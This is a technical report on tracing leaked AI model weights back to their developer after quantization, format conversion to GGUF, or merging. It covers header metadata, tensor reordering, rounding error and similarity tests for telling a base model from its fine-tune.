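# Attributing Leaked AI Model Weights After Quantization, Format Conversion and Merging

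## Leaked weights, file formats and what attribution asks

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they hold what the model has learned. A large language model has billions of them. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can run the model on their own hardware or alter it. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, this lets the company watch for misuse and keep its safeguards in place.

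Weights leak when someone distributes them without the developer's permission. Attribution means deciding who trained the leaked weights. Finding out who copied, converted or leaked them is a separate task, and so is establishing a model's lineage, the chain of models it came from through further training, merging or conversion.

Attribution can be simple when the leaked file is unmodified, because the developer can match it to its own copy. But people quantize model files to fit home computers, convert them between formats, merge them with other models and repost them under new names. Some leaks, including miqu-1-70b in January 2024, reached the public only in quantized form.

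### From the developer's checkpoint to the reposted file

A developer saves a model as a checkpoint, a set of files that holds every weight, usually at 16 bits each. The weights are stored in tensors, large tables of numbers that each belong to one part of the model. Most developers who release full-precision weights use the safetensors format. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file.

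Many users run models through llama.cpp, a free program that works on ordinary computers and needs a different format, GGUF. According to the GGUF specification, which Debian's *gguf.md* reproduces, a single file contains metadata (the model's name, architecture, vocabulary and so on), a description of each tensor, and the weights. The metadata and tensor descriptions together make up the header in the broad sense.

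Converting a model from safetensors to GGUF need not change any weight. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested the conversion on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and reproduced the published 16-bit GGUF file bit for bit from the provider's checkpoint. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but slightly different metadata, so the two files were not identical.

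Quantization does change the weights. It means storing them with fewer bits each, by rounding them to a small set of values. GGUF files do this in blocks. For each block the quantizing program picks a scale, divides every weight by it, and keeps only the nearest whole number, called the code. To run the model, the software multiplies each code by the scale again. Four bits allow sixteen codes, say from −8 to 7. Take a toy block of four weights with a scale of 0.06:

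| Original weight | Weight ÷ 0.06 | Stored code | Code × 0.06 | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7.00 | 7 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| −0.17 | −2.83 | −3 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| −0.31 | −5.17 | −5 | −0.30 | 0.01 |

The four original weights took 64 bits, at 16 bits each, while the codes take 16 bits plus one scale for the block. The original weights can't be recovered from the codes, because many different blocks produce the same ones. A block holding 0.42, −0.19, 0.07 and −0.29 would also become 7, −3, 1 and −5, so nobody who has only the codes can tell which block the developer trained.

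Real formats use larger blocks and more elaborate scales. The quantizing program searches for the scale that leaves the smallest error. It may count some errors more heavily than others using an importance matrix, or imatrix, which is a set of statistics gathered by running the model on sample text. Different choices at this stage produce different files from the same source. Liu and Tsai note that a third party, not the developer, usually makes these choices.

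Someone who steals a model has the same reason to quantize it as a hobbyist does, which is to reduce the memory it needs. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a paper on watermarking, notes that the quantized copy no longer performs exactly the same computation as the original. A developer who reruns its own model to check a suspect copy is therefore working with slightly different numbers than the copy does.

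A dequantized copy is a high-precision file computed from the values in a quantized one. In the toy block it would hold 0.42, −0.18, 0.06 and −0.30, each stored in 16 bits. People make such copies because most tools for training and merging expect high-precision weights. The copy is several times larger than the quantized file and looks like an original, but its values are no closer to the weights the developer trained.

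Once the weights are back in a workable format, people can change them further. A fine-tune is a model made by continuing to train an existing one, typically on a narrower set of data. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the premise that fine-tuning usually changes the parent only a little. A merge is a model made by combining the weights of two or more models without further training. The simplest merge is an average. If one parent has 0.42 in a given position and the other has 0.36, an equal merge has 0.39. The merged file then has neither parent's value in that position, although both contributed to it.

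People repost files at the end of this process, and often in the middle too. The steps have no fixed order, and a file can go through several of them more than once. For example, someone might quantize a model, dequantize it, merge it, quantize it again and upload it without naming any of the models it came from.

### Five questions about a suspect file

An analyst with a suspect file may have to answer any of five questions: whether it is identical to a known file, whether it contains the same weights, whether it shares a base model (the pretrained model that later versions derive from), whether the same developer trained it, and who made or leaked this copy. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

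Analysts can check whether two files are the same by comparing their cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from every byte. If the hashes agree, the files are identical for all practical purposes. If they differ, the analyst learns very little, since altering one metadata field changes the hash. Quantized versions of a developer's original also have different hashes from the original. Liu and Tsai show that quantizing the same weights with the same settings can produce different bytes on different machines, so one original may have several correctly quantized files with different hashes.

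After quantization, almost no weight equals its original, so the analyst has to ask whether the differences are of the size and kind that rounding would produce. A light fine-tune also changes weights by small amounts. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe a tool that compares a model's weights with those of known models, and they concede that at 4 bits and below it cannot distinguish a quantized copy of a base model from a light fine-tune of it. The tool names the same parent in both cases, so the analyst can identify the parent but not the version. In a leak, the version may be the point at issue, for instance when a company has released the base model and kept its fine-tune private.

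Researchers define inheritance between models in slightly different ways. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a 2025 study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if it takes another model's weights and then undergoes training, quantization or merging, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code. That relation runs one way, from parent to child. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) tests for common ancestry, a weaker relation, and its score is the same whichever model comes first. Two companies that each fine-tune the same public base would therefore count as related by this test even though neither took anything from the other, so showing that two models are related is not enough to show copying.

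Distillation falls outside both definitions. In distillation, a developer trains a new model from fresh weights to imitate the outputs of an existing one. The student may behave much like the teacher, but it inherits none of its weights, and Thakur and Khoury class the pair as unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir also say that no method that works on weights can detect distillation.

To trace a base model to its developer, an analyst needs evidence that ties the weights to an organisation: an official release, a signed file, training records, an admission, or a mark the developer planted in the model to recognise it later. Labels are poor substitutes for this evidence. GGUF has metadata fields for the author, the organisation and the parent models, but whoever writes the file can put anything in them or leave them empty. Hugging Face's base model field is optional and unverified, and Bin Adil and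 Aamir cite a measurement by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of models on the site document no parentage.

Some labels are fraudulent. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description of a genuine OpenAI model almost word for word to spread malware. It topped Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated that count.

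Correctly identifying the developer may not reveal anything about the leak, because developers are not the only ones who hold their weights. In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. 林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險*, lists some customers' incomplete model weights among what they reached. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, refers more loosely to datasets and "other AI-related data", and adds that the intruders reached Fireworks's development machines through an outside cloud provider.

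If a customer's weights had turned up online, an exact match with the customer's copy would have identified the owner, but not whether the file came from the owner, the host or the host's supplier. Tracing the leak requires access logs, account records or a mark unique to each recipient's copy. The person who quantized the file may be someone other than the leaker who found it already public.

### Why the evidence needs something to compare with

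An analyst can only measure how closely the weights in a suspect file resemble reference weights, which are weights of known origin. Without reference weights, the analyst can't tell who trained the model, even from a billion weights.

Attribution also requires some idea of how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025 an anonymous group, HonestAGI, published a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued over the number for days, until it appeared beside scores for unrelated pairs, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The comparison made the score look unusually high but did not establish why the two models were similar. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's. The group's analysis then went offline, and no neutral party was able to rerun it.

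Thakur and Khoury score the suspect against the reference model, then score *n* independently trained models against the same reference. They call the suspect related only if its score beats all of theirs. If an unrelated suspect is no different in kind from those *n* models, the chance that it passes by luck is at most 1/(*n* + 1), so nineteen independent models limit it to 5%. Models that share an ancestor are not independent, so ten fine-tunes of one base model count as about one. Since few organisations train large models from scratch, an analyst may struggle to find nineteen with the same number of layers and the same width, as the method requires.

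A gap in the reference set does more damage than a small background set. Bin Adil and Aamir's database covers 37 base models, all public. Their tool can report that a suspect model matches none of these, but it cannot name a model that is not in the database. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) has the same restriction because it defines a model's true sources as a subset of the candidates the analyst supplied, so the correct answer is an empty set if the real source is missing.

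An analyst may attribute a leaked model to the wrong source when the true source is not among the candidates. Liu and Tsai work with publicly available sources, but the source of a leaked closed model is by definition withheld, and its public relatives may be the closest candidates available. *DistDNA* (2026), which identifies models from their responses, describes the absence of the true candidate in its broader-impact statement as an especially likely cause of false attribution.

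The developer has the missing reference and is often the only party that does. It also has an interest in the result, so outsiders must either take its word or get access to weights that it has good reason to guard.

### Who asks, and what they can use

Developers want leaked weights attributed because a leak takes away their control of the model. They put considerable effort into preventing leaks. UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for over a month*, relaying Channel NewsAsia, reports that Anthropic delayed the first training stage of a new model by more than a month while it strengthened its protection against weight theft.

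A court may have to decide whether a defendant copied a model or broke its licence. The ethics statement of *Stemma* (2026) describes its test scores as statistical evidence and advises against using them as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement. *AttnDiff* (2026) warns that mistakes could bring unwarranted copyright disputes on honest open-source developers.

A regulator might instead ask whether a company has trained a large model without declaring it. The relevant evidence would be a model that matches no known base. This evidence is weak, because the result would be the same if the model's base were missing from the database or if the model had been distilled from someone else's.

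The types of evidence differ mainly in what they require. An analyst can read a file's header without any reference weights, but must allow for the possibility that someone has edited it. Comparing weights requires a candidate parent model and an estimate of how much quantization or merging has reduced the resemblance. An analyst who has the suspected source and the exact quantization settings can also attempt re-derivation, which means quantizing the source again and checking whether the result matches the suspect file bit for bit.

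If the weights are too altered to compare, the analyst can run the model and compare its answers with a candidate's, though unrelated models also sometimes agree by chance. A planted mark helps only if the developer inserted it before the leak and kept the key. The most useful evidence of who leaked the file is often in the records of who had access to it.

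## What file headers keep and what conversion removes

An analyst can usually read a model file's header without downloading the model. Both GGUF and safetensors put the header at the front of the file, and Hugging Face's servers will send part of a file on request. A safetensors header is only kilobytes long. GGUF headers are longer because they include the whole vocabulary. Liu and Tsai fetched 8 to 16 MB of each file when they surveyed published GGUF files.

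The converter copies some header entries from the source model, guesses others from the model card or a folder name, and takes the rest from whoever runs it. An analyst who doesn't know which entries are guesses may mistake a folder name for a developer's label.

### Where each entry comes from

Debian's copy of the GGUF specification requires every file to include only an architecture name, a byte alignment and, if quantized, the version of the quantization format. Each architecture also has its own required values, such as the number of layers. Names, authors and parent models are optional, and software should treat a missing entry as unknown.

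People usually make GGUF files with the converter from the llama.cpp project. The table is based on a 2025 version of the project's metadata code and the parts of the converter that handle shapes and vocabulary.

| Header entry | What the converter does | Can the tensors confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, layers, width, attention heads | Copies config.json, the settings file stored with the weights | Largely, from their names and shapes |
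| Vocabulary | Copies the source's tokenizer files | Only its size |
| Chat template | Copies the source's template | No |
| `general.name` | Uses the model card, then config.json, then the folder name | No |
| `general.author` | Uses the model card, or leaves it out | No |
| `general.organization` | Uses the model card, then guesses from config.json | No |
| `general.base_model` entries | Splits up the parent names in the model card | Only with reference weights |
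| Source address | Uses the address in the model card | No |
| `general.quantized_by` | Leaves it out unless the user supplies it | No |
| Type of each tensor | Records the number format it wrote | Yes, since software needs it to read the data |

The user can replace any of the names and addresses by supplying an override file. A model name typed on the command line takes precedence over that file.

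Architecture and shape let an analyst rule out candidates, since a model with 32 layers can't be an unmodified copy of one with 80. But they rarely leave a single candidate, because a fine-tune normally has exactly the same shape as its base and developers borrow one another's designs. For example, llama.cpp handles models from Mistral and IBM with extensions of its Llama code. The vocabulary and the chat template (a short program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads) also persist through conversion and quantization.

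The name fields need more care because the converter builds several of them by splitting an identifier. For example, a config.json file may contain the identifier meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf, which appears in a comment in the code. If there is no model card, the converter turns this into the name "Llama 2 7b Hf" and the organisation "Meta Llama". It also records "hf" as the purpose of the fine-tuning, although those letters only refer to the Hugging Face file format, so the header would describe a base model as a fine-tune.

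The same procedure can hide a real fine-tune. Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama 2 privately, leaves the parent's identifier in config.json and writes no model card. Anyone who converts the stolen folder will produce a file labeled Llama 2, even with no intent to mislead.

The converter's guess may occasionally preserve something useful. It ignores identifiers with more than one slash, which it assumes are local paths. But it accepts a short path such as checkpoints/run-12, and the header then lists an organisation called "Checkpoints" and a model called "Run 12". In a leaked file, such a name could be a remnant of the developer's internal naming, which the developer could check against its own records.

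Files made before July 2024 have fewer of these fields. That month, *convert-\*.py* (Brian, 2024), a change to llama.cpp, introduced the fields for organisation, parent models and quantizer, and began guessing metadata from model cards. Earlier converters took the name from the folder or the command line for many architectures, and wrote a fixed word such as "Qwen" or "Falcon" for others. The header of miqu-1-70b predates the change, so its lack of parent entries isn't suspicious. The change also removed a field for the source's Hugging Face repository, so a file that has it probably came from an older converter.

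The list of tensor types is more detailed than the label in the file's name. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit setting, is a mixture in which some tensors get more bits than others. Liu and Tsai found one publisher using its own mixtures under that label. It stored attention tensors in IBM's granite-4.2-3b in 5-bit and 6-bit formats, where the standard setting used fewer bits, and kept certain tensors in the Qwen3.5 models at 32 bits. An unusual mixture might help an analyst connect two files to one quantizer, but it wouldn't identify who trained the model. This publisher's mixtures also differed between model families, so an analyst would need several of its files to learn its habits.

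### Names, shards and number types

Conversion replaces the original tensor names. In Meta's own Llama files, the query matrix of the first layer is named layers.0.attention.wq.weight. (The query matrix is part of attention, the mechanism that relates each word to the ones before it.) Hugging Face's version of the same model uses model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight, and the GGUF specification recommends blk.0.attn_q.weight. An analyst can't tell from the GGUF name which of the other two the source had. Conversion also replaces a developer's private naming scheme, which would be good evidence that a file came from its internal checkpoint.

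Conversion also changes how the model is divided into files. Developers usually split a large safetensors model into several files, or shards. llama.cpp's converter writes a single GGUF file by default, or splits it at a size the user chooses. Its quantizing program, llama-quantize, has a `--keep-split` option, listed in Debian's *llama-quantize* manual page, but this keeps the shards of the input GGUF file, not those of the developer's release. Shard boundaries in a GGUF file therefore reflect the converter's settings.

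The header of a quantized file lists the new number types and has no standard field for the old ones, so an analyst can't learn from it whether the developer stored the weights in FP16 or BF16, two 16-bit formats. The type declared in the source model's config.json may also be unreliable. Brian's code inspects the first tensor to find the type, and a comment explains that the programmers can't rely on the declared one "because some finetunes lie".

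### Reordered attention rows

In Llama-type models, conversion also reorders rows within the query and key matrices. The values don't change, but a position-by-position comparison will fail on those matrices unless the analyst restores the original row order.

The cause is rotary position embedding, the method these models use to represent word order. It rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the word's position. Each row of the matrix produces one of those numbers. Meta's code pairs neighbouring rows, while Hugging Face's code pairs each row in the first half of a block with its counterpart in the second half. Hugging Face therefore reorders the rows when it imports Meta's weights. *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk*, a user's question on the Hugging Face forum, includes the relevant script. llama.cpp follows Meta's pairing, so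 its converter reverses the reordering.

An attention head is one of several parallel blocks within these matrices. For a head with eight rows the order is:

| Version | Order of the rows |
|---|---|
| Meta's release | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| Hugging Face's safetensors version | 1 3 5 7 2 4 6 8 |
| GGUF file | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |

Only the first and last rows keep their places between the second version and the third, as in larger heads. An analyst who compares a GGUF file directly with the safetensors release would match almost every query and key row with the wrong row. Those matrices would look unrelated while the rest of the model matched closely, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that someone had retrained part of the attention layers. Bin Adil and Aamir built the reversal into their comparison tool, which otherwise returns no result for such files.

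A wrong order also ruins the model. llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path* fixed a conversion route for one 4-bit format that had skipped the reordering. On TinyLlama, a small Llama-type model, the fix reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 4,419 to 43.9. A 16-bit version made from the same weights scored 44.0. So if a suspect copy produces sensible text, its rows are in the order its software expects.

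GGUF has an optional field for tensor layout, but it is of limited help. Under the specification, software should assume that the order matches the original model if the field is missing. Llama has two plausible originals, Meta's and Hugging Face's, and their orders differ. Falcon models need a different correction, because their converter regroups the query, key and value weights.

### Safetensors files, merges and missing parents

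A safetensors header mostly describes the tensors. It can include optional free-text entries, but the format defines no fields for an author, a parent model or a quantizer. That information is in companion files, mainly config.json and the model card, so someone who copies only the weight files loses it. GGUF stores these labels in the same file as the weights, so a label can stay with a leaked model through many reposts, whether or not it is correct.

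Dequantizing a GGUF file into safetensors removes the quantizer's name, the imatrix record and the list of quantized types unless the person making the copy chooses to preserve them, because the safetensors header has no standard place for them. If someone later converts that copy back to GGUF, the converter will generate new labels from whatever model card and folder name it finds.

Merged models have the same weakness. mergekit, a widely used merging program, writes its recipe to a configuration file, lists the parents in a model card, and puts its version number in the index that maps tensors to shards, all of which are separate from the weights. llama.cpp's converter copies the list of parents from the model card into the GGUF header, but its metadata code doesn't read the recipe. GGUF has no standard field for the merging method or for each parent's share, so at best the header keeps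 the parents' names. If someone deletes the model card before converting, the header won't have those names either.

Many models have no such list to begin with. Horwitz and colleagues found that over 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parent, so the converter has nothing to put in their parent fields. An empty field is therefore poor evidence that a developer trained a model from scratch or that a leaker removed something.

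Popular GGUF repositories are better documented. Liu and Tsai could locate public full-precision weights, and any imatrix on record, for 148 of the 198 repositories they scored. They treat this as an upper bound because they counted weights in whatever repository the publisher named as the base model. For a fine-tune, that may be the parent rather than the model the publisher quantized.

### What popular GGUF files record

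In August 2026, Liu and Tsai drew their sample from the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, so the researchers examined one file from each of the other 198, which came from 61 publishers.

None of the files examined recorded the llama.cpp version, compiler, processor type or floating-point settings used in the build, because GGUF has no standard fields for them. All of these can affect the quantized values. The `general.quantization_version` field refers to a revision of the quantization format, not to the program that made the file.

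The header also gives no indirect evidence of which machine quantized the model. When Liu and Tsai quantized one model on two kinds of processor, the metadata was bit-for-bit identical and only the weights differed.

Only 19 of the 198 model cards name the llama.cpp release, and 18 of those follow the standard templates of two publishers. Another search found 60 cards that mention particular platforms or processors, but only for running the model, not for quantizing it. An analyst who wants to rebuild a file exactly must therefore usually guess the environment in which it was quantized. An anonymously leaked file is likely to come with even less information than these popular ones.

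Of the 198 files, 62 carry imatrix entries, which appear when the person quantizing a file supplies an importance matrix. llama.cpp's *quantize* change added these entries to the program. Two of them are counts. The other two give the locations of the imatrix file and the sample text used to compute it, and can include folder names from somebody's computer. *Quantizing Gemma 4's MTP drafters*, a post on the personal blog point.free, warns that uploading such a file can publish usernames, storage volume names and directory layouts.

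The two locations can belong to different people. llama-quantize takes the first from the command the quantizer typed and the second from the imatrix file, where the program that computed the matrix saved it. If a quantizer downloads someone else's imatrix, the header may contain one person's username in the first entry and another's in the second.

Neither entry identifies the model's developer unless the developer quantized the file, and whoever quantized it may not be the leaker. A username can still be a useful lead, because an investigator can look for it in other published files or on the accounts that first shared the model, and can ask a company whether it matches one of its machines.

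The count of 62 files is probably a minimum, because Liu and Tsai treated any file with no imatrix record as one made without an imatrix. They acknowledge that this misclassifies files whose makers hid the record. They mention a `--hide-imatrix` option, but it isn't in the Debian manual page, and point.free's author knew of no way to switch off the record during quantization. The option may exist only in some versions of the software.

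The entries are easy to remove afterwards. The same author used a tool from the gguf package to delete the two locations without changing the weights, which made each file about 190 bytes smaller. He left the counts because they contain no private information. llama-quantize writes the imatrix file's location whenever it writes the counts, so a header with counts but no location shows that someone edited it. Someone trying to hide the edit would delete all four entries.

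### How far to trust a header

A user can invent header entries as easily as delete them. *Metadata Override* (Brian, 2024), a page of the llama.cpp wiki, gives a sample override file for an imaginary "Example Model Six". The file lists OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's BERT as the model's parents and names a made-up person as the quantizer. A user who supplied it would get a GGUF header with these entries, because the converter doesn't check them. The `--override-kv` option in llama-quantize also lets users replace individual entries while quantizing.

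People also change files after publishing them. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports on two models whose uploader hid a malicious program after the last tensor and later rewrote the chat templates to make the models ask users to run it. Programs that load GGUF files ignore anything after the last tensor, whereas the safetensors loader rejects a file with extra bytes. Two GGUF files can therefore hold the same weights but differ in header and length. An analyst should keep a copy of the header with the download date, since the repository may hold a different one later.

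Developers can protect their original files with a digital signature. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, and NVIDIA both provide model signing, in which the publisher signs a list of file hashes. The signature covers only those files. Conversion produces a new file, usually made by a third party, so the developer's signature doesn't authenticate the labels in a GGUF header. The quantizer could sign the GGUF file, but as Liu and Tsai point out, this would only show that the file came from whoever holds the quantizer's key. It wouldn't show that the weights came from the model named in the header.

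An analyst can generally rely on the layer count and tensor types listed in a working file, because falsifying them would stop the model from loading or make its output useless. These entries narrow the search to a family of models. The author and parent entries would bear most directly on attribution, but they are less reliable because someone could falsify them without affecting how the model runs.

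A file path left in a header is more credible than a name that someone chose to display, because most people who leave one probably don't know it is there. But a forger who knows about the field could put another person's username in it, so an investigator should find independent support before accusing anyone.

An analyst can also check the header for contradictions. If the name field refers to a 7-billion-parameter model but the tensors add up to 70 billion weights, the name is wrong, whether someone forged it or the converter picked it up from an old config.json.

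## How much of the original values survives rounding

If a header's labels are missing or untrustworthy, an analyst has to compare the weights with reference weights. Some quantized formats alter the weights far more than others, and the size of this error largely determines whether the analyst can identify a model's version or only its family.

### How GGUF stores a block

The widely used k-quant formats divide each row of a matrix into superblocks of 256 weights, and each superblock into blocks of 16 or 32. Q4_K, the main 4-bit format, uses blocks of 32. The quantizing program works through a superblock as follows:

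1. For each block, it picks a scale (the distance between neighbouring values that the block can hold) and a minimum (the value that code 0 stands for).
2. It gives every weight the code from 0 to 15 whose value is nearest.
3. It tries other scales and minimums and keeps the pair with the smallest total squared error, weighted by the imatrix if there is one.
4. It rounds the eight scales and eight minimums to 6 bits each, stores two 16-bit multipliers that restore their size, and recomputes the codes to suit the rounded scales.

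To read a weight back, the software computes

weight = S × s × code − M × m

where s and m are the block's 6-bit scale and minimum, and S and M are the superblock's multipliers. docs.rs' *oxillama-quant 0.1.2*, the documentation of a software library for these formats, gives this formula and the space each part takes: 128 bytes for the codes, 12 for the scales and minimums, and 4 for the multipliers.

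Suppose a block's weights run from −0.31 to 0.44. Sixteen codes cover that range in fifteen steps of 0.05. A weight of 0.12 lies 8.6 steps above the minimum, so the program stores code 9, and the software later reads it as 0.14.

| Format | Weights per block | Bits per code | Stored for each block | Stored for each superblock | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 32 | 8 | 16-bit scale | Nothing | 8.5 |
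| Q6_K | 16 | 6 | 8-bit scale | 16-bit multiplier | 6.56 |
| Q4_K | 32 | 4 | 6-bit scale, 6-bit minimum | Two 16-bit multipliers | 4.5 |
| Q2_K | 16 | 2 | 4-bit scale, 4-bit minimum | Two 16-bit multipliers | 2.63 |

Q8_0 belongs to an older group of formats without superblocks. ZeroEntropy's *GGUF and the K-Quant Family* explains that those formats use half a bit per weight for their 16-bit scales, and that k-quants use slightly less because they store scales in fewer bits with a shared multiplier.

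Most files mix formats. According to llama.cpp's *llama-quant.cpp*, the code behind llama-quantize, the Q4_K_M preset stores most matrices in Q4_K but uses Q6_K for the output matrix, which turns the model's final state into a score for each vocabulary entry. It also uses Q6_K for the attention value matrix and the last feed-forward matrix in the first eighth of the layers, the last eighth and every third layer in between, which together make up half of the layers. In 70-billion-weight models of the Llama type, the remaining value matrices use Q5_K.

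The Q2_K preset also rounds less severely than its name suggests, because it stores several kinds of matrix in 3-bit or 4-bit formats and the output matrix in Q6_K. Llama 2 7B averages 3.35 bits per weight under Q2_K and 4.84 under Q4_K_M, according to llama.cpp's documentation. An analyst can therefore compare the matrices stored with the most bits, which will be closest to the original.

### From rounding error to cosine similarity

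Analysts often compare two models by parameter cosine similarity (PCS). They lay out each model's weights as one long vector and take the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. PCS is near 1 for copies and near 0 for unrelated models.

Rounding error determines this cosine almost completely. If w is the vector of original weights, ŵ the vector of rounded weights and e = ŵ − w the error, then the relative squared error is D = |e|² / |w|². For example, D = 0.01 means the error vector is a tenth as long as the weight vector.

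A well-fitted quantizer chooses its scales so that no further stretching or shrinking of ŵ would bring it closer to w. The error must then be at right angles to ŵ, because otherwise a small stretch along ŵ would shorten it. In symbols, ŵ·e = 0, and three steps follow:

- w·ŵ = (ŵ − e)·ŵ = |ŵ|²
- |w|² = |ŵ|² + |e|², so |ŵ|² = (1 − D)|w|²
- cosine = w·ŵ / (|w||ŵ|) = |ŵ| / |w| = √(1 − D)

For small D, the cosine is about 1 − D/2. GGUF quantizers don't fit perfectly, because they round their scales and, with an imatrix, minimise a weighted error instead of the plain one. This matters little when D is small. Even if the error were at right angles to the original weights instead of the rounded ones, the cosine would be 1/√(1 + D), which is also about 1 − D/2.

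For numbers that follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), the smallest possible error at each number of bits is a textbook result:

| Bits per weight | Values available | D | Error as a share of the weights' length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.363 | 60% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.118 | 34% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.035 | 19% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.0095 | 10% | 0.995 |

These figures assume a single set of optimally spaced values for the whole matrix. GGUF codes are evenly spaced, which lowers the 4-bit cosine to 0.994. But GGUF also fits a scale to each block of 32 weights, which more than offsets this loss because most blocks contain no extreme weights and can use smaller steps.

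A rough calculation for Gaussian weights, which spreads each block's codes evenly over the range of its weights, gives these estimates:

| Format | Error as a share of the weights' length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.5% | 0.99999 |
| Q6_K | 2% | 0.9998 |
| Q4_K | 8% | 0.997 |
| Q2_K | 33% | 0.95 |

Real weights have more extreme values than a Gaussian, and the estimates leave out both the scale search and the rounding of the scales. The estimates are still close to the one relevant published figure for a real file, the 0.998 that Bin Adil and Aamir measured between a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B and its parent. That figure should be slightly higher than the Q4_K estimate because the Q4_K_M preset stores some matrices in Q6_K.

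Even a 2-bit copy should therefore resemble its parent far more than it resembles an unrelated model. Identifying the family is easy if the analyst has the right reference weights.

### Telling a quantized base from a quantized fine-tune

The version of a model is much harder to identify from cosine similarity. A quantized copy that scores 0.998 against its original has an error of about 6% of the weights' length, since √(1 − 0.998²) is 0.063. A light fine-tune might score 0.9998 against its base, a change of about 2%. If someone quantizes that fine-tune and an analyst compares the result with the base, the quantization error and the fine-tuning change are nearly at right angles, so their squares add: 0.0040 + 0.0004 = 0.0044. The quantized fine-tune therefore scores 0.9978 against the base, compared with 0.9980 for a quantized copy of the base itself.

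The analyst would have to predict an unknown quantizer's rounding error very precisely to conclude anything from that gap. The same 0.998 could also come from a heavier, unquantized fine-tune. A tool that scores a suspect against one candidate at a time therefore works poorly at 4 bits.

The Q6_K matrices in a Q4_K_M file help somewhat because their rounding error is only about 2%. A 2% fine-tune would therefore double the squared difference from the base and lower the cosine from about 0.9998 to 0.9996. An analyst could quantize the base to Q6_K and check whether the suspect differs from the base noticeably more than the quantized copy does.

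There is a better test if both candidates are available at full precision. Call the base A, the fine-tune B and the suspect S. The analyst projects the suspect onto the difference between the candidates:

t = (S − A)·(B − A) / |B − A|²

The score t measures how far S lies from A in the direction of B. A quantized copy of A should score about 0 and a quantized copy of B about 1. Rounding errors scatter the scores around those values with a standard deviation of |e| / (|B − A| × √n), where n is the number of weights compared. With an error |e| of 6.3%, a change |B − A| of 2% and 500,000 sampled weights, the standard deviation is 0.063 / (0.02 × 707), or about 0.0045. The expected scores for copies of A and B are therefore more than 200 standard deviations apart.

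A 2% change can survive a 6% error because rounding erases the change in most weights and exaggerates it in the rest, and over many weights the two effects cancel out. In this example, the step between neighbouring 4-bit values is about eleven times the typical fine-tuning change, so roughly 93% of the weights keep the same code. The others were near the boundary between two codes, and fine-tuning pushed them over it, so each moved by a whole step.

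This result is calculated, not taken from a published experiment. It assumes that rounding errors are unrelated to the fine-tuning changes and independent from one weight to the next, and neither is exactly true. Weights in a block share a scale, so their errors may be correlated. Even if all 32 errors in every block were perfectly correlated, the sample would be equivalent to about 15,600 independent weights, and the standard deviation would still be small, at 0.025.

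A systematic link between the rounding error and the fine-tuning would matter more. Rounding shrinks the weight vector along its own direction by a fraction D, which is 0.4% here. If the fine-tuning only shrank every weight by 2%, the test would count part of the rounding error as fine-tuning, and the two copies would score about 0.2 and 1.2 instead of 0 and 1. Real fine-tuning is unlikely to be that simple, but the example shows that 0.0045 understates the uncertainty. The analyst can correct for this by quantizing A and B in the suspect's format and scoring those copies as well.

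The test can also mislead when the true source is not among the candidates, and in a leak the missing candidate is often the private fine-tune. Bin Adil and Aamir note that fine-tunes from different training runs change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. If the suspect is a third model, C, fine-tuned separately from the same base, it will therefore score close to 0 and look like a copy of A. A score near 0 is good evidence against B but weak evidence for A.

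The most similar published method to this test is Bin Adil and Aamir's, which finds the proportions of a merge. It subtracts the base from the suspect and from every other candidate, then finds the mixture of the candidates' differences that best fits the suspect's. With one other candidate, the best-fitting proportion is exactly t. They tested the method on merges, and no one appears to have published a test of it on quantized siblings. Their sampling would suit such a test because they sample the same positions in every model, about half a million for each kind of matrix.

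### Tensors that quantization leaves alone

llama-quantize doesn't round every tensor. llama.cpp's code exempts all one-dimensional tensors, which include the normalization gains (numbers that rescale the signal at each layer) and any biases (constants added to a matrix's output). It also exempts the gates that route words to experts in mixture-of-experts models, and a number of small matrices in less common designs. Debian's *llama-quant.cpp*, an older version of the code, has almost the same list, so the exemptions don't depend much on when someone made the file.

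A Llama-type model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has two vectors of gains per layer and one at the end, about 266,000 numbers in total. They are a tiny share of the model's seven billion weights, but a quantized file should hold them exactly as its source did. An analyst can compare them with the reference one by one and count the matches. If the person who quantized the model chose `--leave-output-tensor`, the output matrix also stays unrounded, which adds many millions of weights to the comparison.

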